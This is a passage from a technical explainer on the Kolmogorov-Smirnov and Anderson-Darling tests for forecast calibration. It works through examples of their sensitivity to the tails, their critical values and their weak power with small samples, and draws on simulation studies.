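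Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the counting test looks at only one point, chosen in advance, but D loses much more power in the tails than in the middle. Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner (2016), in *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels*, measure this with the *local level*, the probability that a particular sorted outcome leads the test to reject a calibrated forecaster. They give a large-sample formula for the one-sided test, which looks only for too many low PIT values. At the 5 per cent significance level, the formula gives a local level of about 1 in 140 for the median outcome, 1 in 425 at the lower quartile, 1 in 44,000 a tenth of the way up and 1 in 100 million a twentieth of the way up.

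The few lowest outcomes can't cause rejection, however low they are. In a set of ten, the fourth-lowest PIT value could be exactly 0 and the gap there would be only 0.4. So the forecasts could have treated four of the ten temperatures as impossible, and the forecaster would still pass if the other six fell roughly where they should. The same is true of 13 outcomes in a hundred and 42 in a thousand. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) has an example with 20 observations tested against a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where five of the observations are above one million. Any one of the five proves the distribution wrong, but D is 0.25 and the p-value is 0.14. With 500 such observations among 200,000, the p-value is 0.16.

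The PIT also hides how extreme an outcome was. If the first day's temperature had been −36 degrees instead of 9, it would have been 25 standard deviations below the forecast mean. The PIT value would have fallen from 0.0062 to practically zero, and the first gap would have risen from 0.094 to 0.100. D would still be 0.141, because the largest gap is at the third-lowest outcome.

Goldman and Kaplan point out that, away from the median, D is also not equally sensitive to too many and too few outcomes. Having too few outcomes below the 5th percentile can never produce a gap of more than 0.05 there. With ten outcomes, all of them could fall above the 40th percentile of their forecasts without the gap there exceeding the critical value, though this would happen to a calibrated forecaster only 0.6 per cent of the time. D is therefore especially poor at detecting a tail that contains fewer outcomes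 than forecast.

### Bias and errors of width

Jager and Wellner note that as the number of outcomes grows, D approaches the largest gap between the true distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution. The larger this gap, the easier the error is to detect with the test. The calculations below assume normal forecasts and normal outcomes. In the biased cases, the outcomes are higher on average than forecast, but their spread matches the forecast.

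| Error in the forecasts | Largest true gap | Forecast percentile where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.25 standard deviations | 0.099 | 55th |
| Bias of 0.5 standard deviations | 0.197 | 60th |
| Bias of 1 standard deviation | 0.383 | 69th |
| Spread ratio 1.4 | 0.081 | 12th and 88th |
| Spread ratio 1.5 | 0.097 | 11th and 89th |
| Spread ratio 2 | 0.161 | 9th and 91st |
| Spread ratio 3 | 0.242 | 6th and 94th |

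A bias of half a standard deviation produces a largest gap of 0.197, twice that from a spread ratio of 1.5. The outcomes would have to be about 2.4 times as spread out as forecast for an error of width to produce the same gap. Forecasts that are too wide are no easier to detect, since a spread ratio of 0.5 gives the same largest gap as a ratio of 2.

Bias produces larger gaps than overconfidence because it moves all the PIT values in the same direction. If temperatures average half a standard deviation warmer than forecast, only 40 per cent of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 60th percentile, and the shortfall grows from the bottom of the range up to that point. Overconfidence pushes the PIT values towards both ends. With a spread ratio of 1.5, about 21 per cent of outcomes fall below the forecasts' 11th percentile, but the excess shrinks to zero at the median. The upper half has an equal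 gap in the other direction, and D measures only one of them. These gaps are also near the ends of the range, where the fixed critical value is hardest to justify.

Stephens reached a similar conclusion from power simulations. D and the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which is based on the average squared gap, were better at detecting a wrong mean, while Kuiper's and Watson's statistics were better at detecting a wrong variance. D, the best known of the four, tended to be the least powerful overall.

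In samples as small as ten, chance gaps can hide either error. A calibrated forecaster's average D at that size is 0.27, which is larger than the true gap from a half-standard-deviation bias and nearly three times the true gap from a spread ratio of 1.5.

### What a rejection says about the location of the error

Goldman and Kaplan partly answer Diebold's complaint that a rejection gives no guidance about what went wrong. They show that the tester can reject the forecast CDF at every point where the gap exceeds the critical value, and the probability of rejecting it at even one point where it is correct is still no more than 5 per cent. If ten PIT values are mostly low and the gap exceeds 0.409 only between 0.2 and 0.3, the tester can conclude that the forecasts gave too little probability to outcomes below those percentiles. Because this conclusion is about cumulative probability, the cause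 may lie at lower percentiles. An excess of outcomes below the 5th percentile also raises the curve at higher percentiles, but the gap may not exceed the critical value until nearer the middle.

### Attempts to make the test more sensitive to the tails

*A Modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test Sensitive to Tail Alternatives* (Mason and Schuenemeyer, 1983) combines D with Rényi-type statistics, which use the ratio between the observed and expected shares of outcomes near each end of the forecast distribution instead of the difference. The paper provides critical values for two versions of the test, one for tails that are heavier than forecast and one for tails that are lighter.

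For the ten temperatures, the ratio gives a much smaller p-value than D. The coldest day has a PIT value of 0.0062, so a tenth of the outcomes lie in a region where the forecasts put 0.62 per cent of the probability, a ratio of 16. For a calibrated forecaster, the ratio reaches r somewhere along the curve with probability 1/r, so the probability of a ratio of at least 16 is about 6 per cent. Allowing for equally large ratios at the warm end roughly doubles this to 12 per cent, which is still not a rejection but is much closer to one than D's p-value of 0.97. A combined test has to divide its 5 per cent of false alarms between D and the ratios, so it loses some power against bias.

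Other versions change how the test measures the gap. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012), motivated by floods, earthquakes and financial crashes, uses the largest scaled gap, and its critical values are for large samples. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) compares two samples and replaces the yes-or-no score behind the empirical CDF with scores that grow with a value's distance from the point in question. A tester checking forecasts would need to use errors measured in standard deviations to benefit from this, because 9 degrees and −36 degrees are only 0.006 apart on the PIT scale.

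## The Anderson-Darling test and its weighting of the tails

The Anderson-Darling test scales each gap between the empirical CDF and the diagonal by the gap expected from chance at that point, then averages the results over the whole range. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap, and a gap of 0.1 counts the same wherever it occurs. An older statistic, intermediate between the two, averages the gaps without scaling them.

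### The unweighted average

Harald Cramér and Richard von Mises developed the older statistic around 1930. The Cramér-von Mises statistic is

W² = n ∫ [F_n(u) − u]² du, integrated from 0 to 1,

or n times the average squared gap. The factor n keeps W² on the same scale as outcomes accumulate, because squared chance gaps shrink in proportion to 1/n. For a calibrated forecaster the squared gap at u averages u(1−u)/n. W² therefore averages the mean of u(1−u), which is 1/6, whatever the number of outcomes.

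The empirical CDF is flat between one PIT value and the next, so the integral reduces to a sum:

W² = 1/(12n) + Σ [u(i) − (2i−1)/(2n)]².

With ten outcomes, (2i−1)/(2n) takes the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and W² grows as the sorted PIT values move away from them. For the ten temperature forecasts, W² is 0.056, a third of its average for a calibrated forecaster. Stephens compares (W² − 0.4/n + 0.6/n²)(1 + 1/n) with 0.461 at the 5 per cent level. Here the corrected value is 0.024, so the test does not reject calibration.

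W² reflects both the excess of cold surprises and the excess of warm ones, whereas D reflects only one of them. But W² does not weight the gaps, so the tails still have little influence on it.

### Dividing by the chance variance

Anderson and Darling's statistic puts a weight of 1/[u(1−u)] on each squared gap:

A² = n ∫ [F_n(u) − u]² / [u(1−u)] du.

The weight is lowest at the forecast median and rises steeply towards both ends:

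| Forecast percentile | Weight 1/[u(1−u)] |
|---|---|
| 50th | 4 |
| 25th or 75th | 5.3 |
| 5th or 95th | 21 |
| 1st or 99th | 101 |
| 0.1th or 99.9th | 1,001 |

Together with the factor n, this weight divides each squared gap between the empirical CDF and the diagonal by u(1−u)/n, the gap's variance for a calibrated forecaster. A² is therefore the average, over all forecast percentiles, of the squared gap measured in standard deviations. For a calibrated forecaster, the squared gap in these units has an expected value of exactly 1 at every percentile, so A² does too, whatever the number of outcomes.

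In the ten temperature forecasts, the lowest and highest tenths of the range together account for 26 per cent of W² and 61 per cent of A². Stephens (1979), in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic*, recommended A² largely because it gives the tails more weight, since people testing fit often want to guard against outlying observations there.

### From the integral to a formula

Nobody needs to integrate anything to calculate A². Suppose the empirical CDF has the constant height c over some stretch. The weighted squared gap there splits into three simple pieces,

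(c − u)² / [u(1−u)] = c²/u + (1−c)²/(1−u) − 1,

and its integral is c² ln u − (1−c)² ln(1−u) − u. Between u(i) and u(i+1) the height c is i/n, so the tester can evaluate this expression at both ends of each stretch and add up the differences.

Most of the terms combine. The pieces containing −u add up to −1 over the whole range, which becomes −n after multiplication by n. Each ln u(i) appears twice, with coefficient (i−1)²/n² where one stretch ends and −i²/n² where the next begins, for a total of −(2i−1)/n². In the same way, ln(1−u(i)) has a total coefficient of −(2n−2i+1)/n². Multiplying by n gives

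A² = −n − (1/n) Σ [(2i−1) ln u(i) + (2n−2i+1) ln(1−u(i))].

The usual version counts the second logarithm from the top of the list downwards, so that both logarithms share one coefficient:

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i−1) [ln u(i) + ln(1−u(n+1−i))].

NIST, the US standards institute, prints this second version in its statistics handbook. For the ten forecasts, the calculation is:

| i | ln u(i) | ln(1−u(11−i)) | (2i−1) × their sum |
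|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.082 | −5.082 | −10.163 |
| 2 | −2.706 | −2.706 | −16.236 |
| 3 | −1.841 | −1.841 | −18.410 |
| 4 | −1.294 | −1.294 | −18.112 |
| 5 | −0.866 | −0.866 | −15.583 |
| 6 | −0.546 | −0.546 | −12.012 |
| 7 | −0.321 | −0.321 | −8.334 |
| 8 | −0.173 | −0.173 | −5.183 |
| 9 | −0.069 | −0.069 | −2.351 |
| 10 | −0.006 | −0.006 | −0.237 |

The two logarithm columns match because each cold error in the example has a warm error of the same size. The last column sums to −106.62, so A² = −10 + 10.66 = 0.66.

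A calibrated forecaster gets a larger A² than this about 59 per cent of the time, so the test does not reject the forecasts. The p-value is still well below the 0.97 that D gives. As with D, the artificially even spacing of the errors keeps the statistic low.

### Critical values

The distribution of A² for a calibrated forecaster doesn't depend on the forecast distributions, for the same reason as with D. In large samples its critical values are:

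| Significance level | Critical value of A² |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.933 |
| 5 per cent | 2.492 |
| 1 per cent | 3.857 |

Unlike D and W², A² needs almost no correction for small samples. Stephens simulated the test with five observations and got critical values of 1.94 at the 10 per cent level and 2.54 at the 5 per cent level. He concluded that the large-sample values can be used for any sample of five or more. He credits Peter Lewis with showing in 1961 how quickly the distribution of A² approaches its large-sample form.

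For a single outcome, the formula becomes A² = −1 − ln[u(1−u)]. If the forecast is calibrated, this exceeds 2.714 with probability 5 per cent, when the outcome lies in the lowest or highest 2.5 per cent of its forecast distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects in the same cases, so the two tests can differ only when there are two or more outcomes. Using the large-sample critical value of 2.492 with one outcome would reject 6.3 per cent of calibrated forecasters.

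Marsaglia and Marsaglia, in *Evaluating the Anderson-Darling Distribution*, note that apart from this one case, mathematicians have found only the large-sample limit. For every other n they give a procedure accurate to the fourth digit, built from simulated distributions of ten billion values each.

Published sources disagree slightly about the 1 per cent critical value. Giles (2000), in *A Saddlepoint Approximation to the Distribution Function of the Anderson-Darling Test Statistic*, says that 3.857 is correct and that the 3.880 in an earlier paper is a mistake. According to StatsRef's online reference page *Anderson-Darling*, Marsaglia's later calculation gave 3.878, which is closer to 3.880. A tester who uses 3.857 rejects about 1.02 per cent of calibrated forecasters instead of 1 per cent.

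### What A² adds together

The large-sample distribution of A² also shows how the test weights different errors. Giles describes it as the distribution of an infinite weighted sum of independent squared standard normal variables. The weights are 1/(j(j+1)) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, starting with 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. They add up to 1, which matches the mean of A².

Each term in the sum corresponds to one kind of departure from uniformity. The first term, with half the total weight, depends only on the average of the PIT values, so it responds to bias. The second, with a sixth of the weight, depends on whether the PIT values lie too far from 0.5 or too close to it, so it responds to forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. Later terms respond to finer patterns, such as the butterfly shape in the S&P 500 returns.

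In the ten forecasts the bias term is exactly zero, because the errors balance. The width term contributes 0.43 of the 0.66 total, against an average of 0.17 for a calibrated forecaster. Tested on its own, this term would not lead to rejection at the 5 per cent level, since chance produces a larger one about 11 per cent of the time. It is even harder to detect in A², which adds the chance variation in all the other terms and gives the bias term three times the weight.

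### What one surprising outcome does

Below the lowest PIT value, the empirical CDF is zero, so the gap is u and the weighted squared gap is close to u. This region adds almost nothing to A². Just above a very low PIT value, however, the empirical CDF has jumped to 1/n while u is still tiny, so the weighted squared gap is about 1/(n²u), which is very large.

The formula gives the result directly. If the lowest PIT value is close to 0, it adds about −ln(u)/n to A², and a highest value close to 1 adds −ln(1−u)/n. The size of this term depends on how improbable the forecast made the outcome and on how many outcomes there are:

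| Forecast probability of an outcome that low | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 2.76 | 1.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.14 | 2.07 | 0.41 |

Because of the logarithm, A² rises by only 2.3/n (0.23 with ten outcomes) each time an outcome becomes ten times less probable under the forecast.

Whether one extreme outcome is enough for a rejection depends on the rest of the sample. If one PIT value is a very small number u and the others are drawn at random from the uniform distribution, A² averages 1 + (−ln u − 2)/n. For a one-in-a-million outcome, this average is 3.4 with five outcomes, which is above the 5 per cent critical value. With ten outcomes it is 2.2, which is below it, even though a calibrated forecaster would have an outcome that extreme, at either end, in only about 2 of every 100,000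 sets of ten.

If the first day in the temperature example had been colder than 9 degrees and the other nine had stayed the same, D would still be 0.141, but A² would depend on how cold the day was. At 2 degrees, which is 6 standard deviations below the forecast mean, A² would be 2.22 and the Anderson-Darling test would still not reject. At 1 degree A² would be 2.54, just enough for a rejection, and at −36 degrees it would be about 32.

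A² therefore avoids the worst failure of D, which can pass a forecast even when four of ten outcomes were impossible under it. But A² is not very sensitive to a single surprising outcome unless the forecast made that outcome nearly impossible. A tester who only wanted to know whether the most extreme outcome was too extreme would do better to calculate the probability of a maximum surprise at least that large.

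### PIT values of exactly 0 or 1

A PIT value of exactly 0 or 1 makes A² infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In principle this is the right result, since a forecast that gave no probability to what happened was wrong, regardless of later outcomes.

In practice, most PIT values of zero occur because many forecasts exist only as a set of simulated values. The obvious PIT value is then the share of simulations at or below the outcome. If a forecast has 3,000 simulated values and the outcome is lower than all of them, this share is 0, but the forecaster never meant that the outcome was impossible. The simulations show only that its probability was small, probably below one in a thousand.

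Rounding can cause the same problem in forecasts that have an exact formula. In double-precision arithmetic, the normal CDF rounds to exactly 1 for outcomes more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, while an outcome equally far below the mean gets a tiny positive PIT value. A program that doesn't calculate the upper tail separately can therefore return an infinite A² for an extremely warm outcome and a finite one for an equally extreme cold outcome.

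Formenti and colleagues, who test interest-rate models for a bank, avoid infinite values by adjusting the ranks. An outcome can fall in N+1 positions among N simulated values, and they assign these positions the PIT values 1/(N+2), 2/(N+2), ..., (N+1)/(N+2). They use 3,000 simulations, so an outcome below all of them gets a PIT value of 1/3,002. With five outcomes, this adds 1.6 to A², no matter how far below the simulations the outcome fell.

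The choice of floor can decide the test. Suppose the coldest of the ten temperatures had a PIT value of exactly 0, with the other nine unchanged:

| Smallest PIT value allowed | A² | Result at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3,002 | 0.94 | Not rejected |
| 1 in 10 billion (10⁻¹⁰) | 2.44 | Not rejected, narrowly |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.83 | Rejected |

Programmers often choose a floor like the last two only to stop a program from crashing, but such a floor can change the conclusion about the forecaster without anyone noticing. A floor based on the number of simulations is easier to defend, because it reflects how much can be learned from them. With this floor, however, A² can't distinguish an outcome just outside the simulated range from one far outside it. A tester who finds outcomes outside the range should report their number along with A².

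### Piles in the tails and clusters in the middle

When Stephens compared the power of these statistics in 1972, he had few results for A² as a test of fit to a fully specified distribution. By 1979 several studies had tested for uniformity using samples from distributions that concentrated values near 0, near 1, at both ends or around 0.5. Stephens concluded that A² is good at detecting an excess of values near 0 or 1, but that other statistics based on the empirical CDF are more suitable when values cluster near 0.5.

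A² gives the tails extra weight, but a cluster of outcomes in the middle leaves the tails empty, and an empty tail can produce only a small gap. With ten outcomes, an empty lowest tenth of the range contributes 0.05 to A², while the same region contributes 0.10 on average for a calibrated forecaster. Too many outcomes in a tail, by contrast, can raise A² without limit.

A forecaster with very wide distributions might produce ten PIT values spaced evenly from 0.275 to 0.725. All ten outcomes then fall in the middle half of their forecast distributions, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster only once in 1,024 sets of ten. Yet A² is 1.28, and a calibrated forecaster gets a value at least that high nearly a quarter of the time. If the ten values are instead scattered at random between 0.25 and 0.75, A² averages 1.6, which is still below the 10 per cent critical value.

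Watson's statistic, a variant of W² that is unaffected by any overall shift in the PIT values, does reject uniformity for the ten evenly spaced values at the 5 per cent level. With Stephens's small-sample correction it is 0.222, above the critical value of 0.187.

### Other weights

Statisticians have tried many weights other than the one in A². One family separates the two tails. Because 1/[u(1−u)] equals 1/u + 1/(1−u), A² is the sum of a lower-tail statistic with weight 1/u and an upper-tail statistic with weight 1/(1−u). A tester who worries only about unexpectedly low outcomes can use the lower-tail statistic alone. Other proposals use steeper weights, such as 1/u^1.5 or 1/u² for the lower tail. Formenti and colleagues instead raise the whole scaled gap to a higher power, to make the test more sensitive to forecasts that are too narrow.

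Stoltmann and Sulewski (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of modified Anderson–Darling goodness-of-fit tests for normality*, compared 29 tests, including most of these variants, on samples of 10 and 20 observations. They used a million simulated samples to set the critical values and 100,000 samples from each of many non-normal distributions to measure power. Some of these distributions were very close to normal and others were far from it.

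The steepest weights had mixed results. One test in the comparison uses both 1/u² and 1/(1−u)² as weights. Against a symmetric, heavy-tailed distribution from the Pearson family, it detected the departure in 25 per cent of samples of 20, compared with 19 per cent for ordinary A². Against a symmetric mixture of a normal and a non-normal component, its power was 13 per cent with 10 observations and 12 per cent with 20, while the power of ordinary A² rose from 17 to 29 per cent on the same samples.

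Stoltmann and Sulewski found that, for at least some distributions, most of the steeply weighted tests got worse with more data or had a similar fault. A likely reason is that, with a weight of 1/u², the average of the statistic for a calibrated forecaster is infinite, because the weight rises faster than the chance variance falls as u approaches 0. One or two extreme observations then dominate the result, and the critical value has to keep rising with the sample size to allow for them. In the comparison it rose from 6.9 with 10 observations to 12.7 with 20, while the critical value of ordinary A² rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

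Stoltmann and Sulewski's own modification keeps the weight the same but changes the cumulative share given to each observation. The formula for A² implicitly gives the i-th sorted observation a share of (i−½)/n, and they replaced this with other values between (i−1)/n and i/n, or slightly different fractions. Changes that treated the two tails equally made almost no difference to power. Using (i−1)/n put more emphasis on the upper tail, and against one right-skewed distribution it raised power with 10 observations from 29 to 34 per cent. Using i/n lowered it to 23 per cent. The pattern reversed for left-skewed distributions, so the modification helps only if the tester knows in advance which way the data will be skewed.

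These results apply only indirectly to forecasts. The 29 tests check whether a sample comes from some normal distribution, with the mean and standard deviation estimated from the sample itself, which is why the critical values for A² are near 0.7 instead of 2.492. This estimation removes any bias or error in width before the test, leaving only errors of shape, such as skewness or heavy tails. A calibration test uses the forecaster's stated mean and standard deviation, so bias and wrong widths remain in the PIT values. A weight that works well for detecting errors of shape may not be the best one for detecting bias or wrong widths.

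## Why few observations let miscalibrated forecasts pass

Neither test rejected the ten temperature forecasts, although the outcomes were 1.4 times as spread out as the forecasts implied. That could be bad luck, since the errors were evenly spaced, which kept both statistics low. A fairer trial is to choose one kind of miscalibration, simulate many random sets of outcomes that have it, and count how often each test rejects.

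In the main example below, the forecasts have the wrong width. Every forecast is a standard normal distribution, and the outcomes are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the spread ratio. The example covers any normal forecaster with the right centre but a width that is wrong by a constant factor, because dividing the errors by the forecast standard deviation gives this same case.

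### Rejection rates with ten outcomes

Guchenko (2026), in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics*, simulated exactly this case. The critical values came from simulated samples of calibrated forecasts, so each test rejects 5 per cent of calibrated forecasters. With ten outcomes, the tests rejected these percentages of forecasters:

| Spread ratio | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Anderson-Darling |
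|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 (calibrated) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 12.9 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 97.1 |

A spread ratio of 1.5 is a serious fault, because the forecaster's 90 per cent intervals contain only 73 per cent of outcomes. Yet the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test passes such a forecaster 87 per cent of the time, and the Anderson-Darling test 67 per cent. At a ratio of 2, the intervals contain 59 per cent of outcomes, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test still passes three forecasters in four.

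In the upper half of the table, forecasters whose distributions are somewhat too wide fail less often than calibrated ones. Doubling the width of calibrated forecasts would cut the risk of failing the Anderson-Darling test from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

### How many outcomes D needs

As outcomes accumulate, D settles near the largest gap between the true distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution, while its critical value shrinks roughly as 1.358/√n. For a spread ratio of 1.5 the true gap is 0.097, and the critical value falls to that size at about 190 outcomes. It takes about 70 outcomes for a ratio of 2 and about 950 for a ratio of 1.2. The number is much larger at 1.2 because the true gap is only 0.044, and halving the gap quadruples the number of outcomes needed.

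At these sample sizes, the gap between the empirical and forecast CDFs exceeds the critical value in about half of all samples, measured where the true gap is widest. With fewer outcomes, the test rejects only if chance makes the observed gap larger than the true one. With a ratio of 2 and ten outcomes, the true gap is widest near the forecasts' 9th percentile, below which 25 per cent of outcomes fall instead of 9. To exceed the critical value of 0.409 there, at least five of the ten outcomes must fall below that point, where the average is two or three. This happens about 8 per cent of the time. An equally large gap is as likely in the opposite tail, and gaps elsewhere on the curve bring the total rejection rate to Guchenko's 25 per cent.

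A ratio of 0.5 gives the same true gap, 0.161, but near the 25th percentile. Only 9 per cent of outcomes fall below that percentile, instead of 25. A shortfall there can't exceed 0.25, and the critical value doesn't drop that low until there are about 29 outcomes. With ten outcomes, D can reject only if they also bunch to one side by chance. So although the true gaps are equal, the rejection rate is 25 per cent for the forecaster who is too narrow by a factor of two and 5 per cent for the one who is too wide by the same factor.

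### The average of A² for a miscalibrated forecaster

For A² one can work out the average exactly. Let G(u) be the true probability that a PIT value is at or below u. A calibrated forecaster has G(u) = u, and in the normal example G(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/s), where Φ is the standard normal CDF and s is the spread ratio. With G(u) in place of u, the earlier formulas give F_n(u) a mean of G(u) and a variance of G(u)(1−G(u))/n. The average squared distance from any fixed point is the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from that point:

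E[(F_n(u) − u)²] = G(u)(1−G(u))/n + (G(u) − u)².

Multiplying by n, dividing by u(1−u) and integrating over the range gives

E[A²] = V + nS, where

V = ∫ G(1−G) / [u(1−u)] du and S = ∫ (G−u)² / [u(1−u)] du.

S measures the systematic misfit, and its contribution grows with every outcome. V is the chance variation of the empirical CDF, measured in the units that would be right for a calibrated forecaster. It doesn't depend on n. A calibrated forecaster has V = 1 and S = 0, which is why A² averages 1 at every sample size. Numerical integration gives these values for the normal example:

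| Spread ratio | V | S | Average A², n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 50 | Outcomes until the average reaches 2.492 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.081 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 4.50 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.034 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 55 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.010 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.76 | 123 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.058 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 4.56 | 14 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.204 | 3.52 | 4.54 | 12.7 | from the start |

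The critical value of A² is about 2.49 whether there are five outcomes or five hundred, which is 1.49 above the calibrated average. At a spread ratio of 1.5, the systematic gap raises the average by 0.058 per outcome, so ten outcomes raise it by only 0.58. Until there are about 12 outcomes, the extra chance variation in an overconfident forecaster's outcomes, which enters through V, adds more to A² than the systematic gap does. A² therefore catches small sets of overconfident forecasts mainly when one or two outcomes land far out in a tail, which is largely luck.

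Even when the average A² is above the critical value, the test may reject less than half the time, because a few very large values pull the average up. The average is still a fair guide to how many outcomes it takes for the test to start detecting an error. It takes well over a hundred if the forecast's width is off by 20 per cent, and a dozen or two if it is off by 50 per cent.

### Forecasts that are too wide

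When the forecasts are too wide, few outcomes reach the tails. The empirical CDF is then nearly always close to 0 at the low end and close to 1 at the high end, and it varies less by chance than it would for a calibrated forecaster, so V falls below 1. If the distributions are 50 per cent too wide (a ratio of 2/3), V is 0.63 and S is only 0.034. The average A² is then 0.63 + 0.034n, which stays below a perfect forecaster's average of 1 until there are about 11 outcomes.

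One hump-shaped distribution of PIT values allows the same calculation by hand. Suppose their density is 6u(1−u), so that G(u) = 3u² − 2u³. Then G(u) − u = −u(1−u)(1−2u), and the integrals reduce to polynomials:

S = ∫ u(1−u)(1−2u)² du = 1/30, V = ∫ u(1−u)(3−2u)(1+2u) du = 19/30.

The average of A² is therefore (19 + n)/30, which reaches 1 at n = 11. The PIT values have a variance of 1/20, compared with 1/12 for uniform values. In the normal example, a spread ratio of 0.67 also gives a variance of 1/20, so the two calculations agree.

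Ebner, Liebenberg and Visagie (2021), in *A New Omnibus Test of Fit*, simulated this hump with 30 and 50 outcomes, using 50,000 samples for each. They also simulated a U-shaped distribution of PIT values whose variance matches a spread ratio of 1.55, which makes a near mirror image of the hump. The percentages rejected were:

| PIT values | Outcomes | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Cramér-von Mises | Anderson-Darling |
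|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hump (too wide) | 30 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| U (too narrow) | 30 | 27 | 28 | 67 |
| Hump (too wide) | 50 | 23 | 25 | 37 |
| U (too narrow) | 50 | 43 | 46 | 86 |

With 30 outcomes the Anderson-Darling test is six times as likely to reject the narrow forecasts as the wide ones.

Statisticians call a test *biased* against an error if it rejects forecasts with that error less often than it rejects calibrated ones. Blinov and Lemeshko, in *The Comparative Analysis of Tests in the Problem of Testing the Hypothesis*, compared more than 30 versions of uniformity tests and found that most are biased in small samples when the PIT values form a mild hump (a spread ratio of about 0.79). The exceptions include Watson's and Kuiper's statistics and the chi-square test. The bias disappears with more outcomes, but the classical tests remain weak for some time. With 100 outcomes and a 10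 per cent significance level, the Anderson-Darling test rejected 51 per cent of such forecasts, the Cramér-von Mises test 36 per cent and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test 32 per cent, while the best test in the comparison rejected 88 per cent.

Guchenko reports matching results at the 5 per cent level for ratios of 0.8 and 1.2. With 50 outcomes, the Anderson-Darling test rejected 7 per cent of the forecasters whose distributions were too wide and 21 per cent of those whose distributions were too narrow. With 100 outcomes, it rejected 23 and 35 per cent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's rejection rates differed less between the two groups but were lower overall, at 8 and 11 per cent with 50 outcomes and 15 per cent for both with 100.

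### Five outcomes

Banks that check long-range forecasts often have even fewer than ten outcomes. Formenti and colleagues studied the Anderson-Darling test because they had only five outcomes for interest-rate forecasts two years ahead. In the same normal example, they found that the test rejected 22 per cent of samples of five at a spread ratio of 1.5 and about half at a ratio of 2. A bank whose model gives only half the true standard deviation of interest rates would therefore pass about as often as it failed.

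They also compared the Anderson-Darling test with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on simulated interest-rate series, running 10,000 simulations per setting. The Anderson-Darling test rejected more often with five outcomes, and results were similar with 10, 25 and 100. In their normal simulations, the difference in rejection rates between too-wide and too-narrow forecasts shrinks as outcomes accumulate, and they describe the rates as symmetric by 100 outcomes. That holds for errors large enough that both kinds of forecast are almost certain to be rejected. Guchenko's figures of 23 and 35 per cent show that it doesn't yet hold for errors of about 20 per cent, even though a ratio of 0.8 is proportionally slightly further from 1 than a ratio of 1.2.

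Small samples let miscalibrated forecasts pass because the term nS is small when n is small. Formenti and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to the denominator of A², the variance u(1−u)/n, which is large when there are few observations. But the squared chance gaps in the numerator grow at the same rate, so the two cancel. The denominator also can't explain the asymmetry between forecasts that are too wide and too narrow, since it depends only on u and n and is the same for both. Their other remark, that a distribution wider than forecast produces outliers even in a handful of draws, explains the asymmetry better, and V quantifies this effect.

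### The rule of fifty observations

The same paper proposes a warning level of 50 observations, based on the criterion that the integral of the empirical CDF over the whole range should have a standard deviation below 10 per cent of its mean. But the paper's formula for this ratio, √(n + 8/3)/(n + 1), gives 14 per cent at n = 50 and doesn't fall below 10 per cent until n = 101.

The formula is also wrong because it implies that the variance of the integral approaches 1/(4n) in large samples. The covariance of the empirical CDF, min(u, v) − uv, integrates to 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so the variance is 1/(12n). With that correction, the ratio is 1/√(3n), which is 8 per cent at n = 50 and drops below 10 per cent at n = 34.

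Neither 34 nor 101 is much of a guide to whether a test will work. The integral of the empirical CDF equals one minus the average PIT value, and in the normal example the average PIT value is 0.5 whatever the spread ratio, so even a very precise estimate of it gives no information about width. The number of outcomes needed depends on the size and kind of the error. With 50 outcomes, the Anderson-Darling test misses a spread ratio of 1.2 four times out of five.

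### Bias, shape and fat tails

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also mostly comes last in comparisons across other kinds of error. Noceti, Smith and Hodges (2003), in *An evaluation of tests of distributional forecasts*, applied five statistics to the PIT values of forecasts with the wrong mean, variance, skewness (lopsidedness) or kurtosis (weight in the tails). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic had the lowest power of the five, and the Anderson-Darling statistic always had more power than it did. De Gooijer (2006), in *Power of the Neyman Smooth Test for Evaluating Multivariate Forecast Densities*, found the same weakness in forecasts of two quantities at once. In one of his simulations, the forecaster treated two correlated quantities as independent, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected less often than the alternatives he tried, with both 50 and 100 outcomes.

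Guchenko's results include one exception to the ranking. With ten outcomes and a spread ratio between 0.3 and 0.8, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects more often than the Anderson-Darling test, although over much of that range both reject less often than they would reject a calibrated forecaster. The two tests differ less in detecting bias. If the outcomes are on average half a standard deviation higher than forecast, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects 27 per cent of sets of ten and the Anderson-Darling test 33 per cent.

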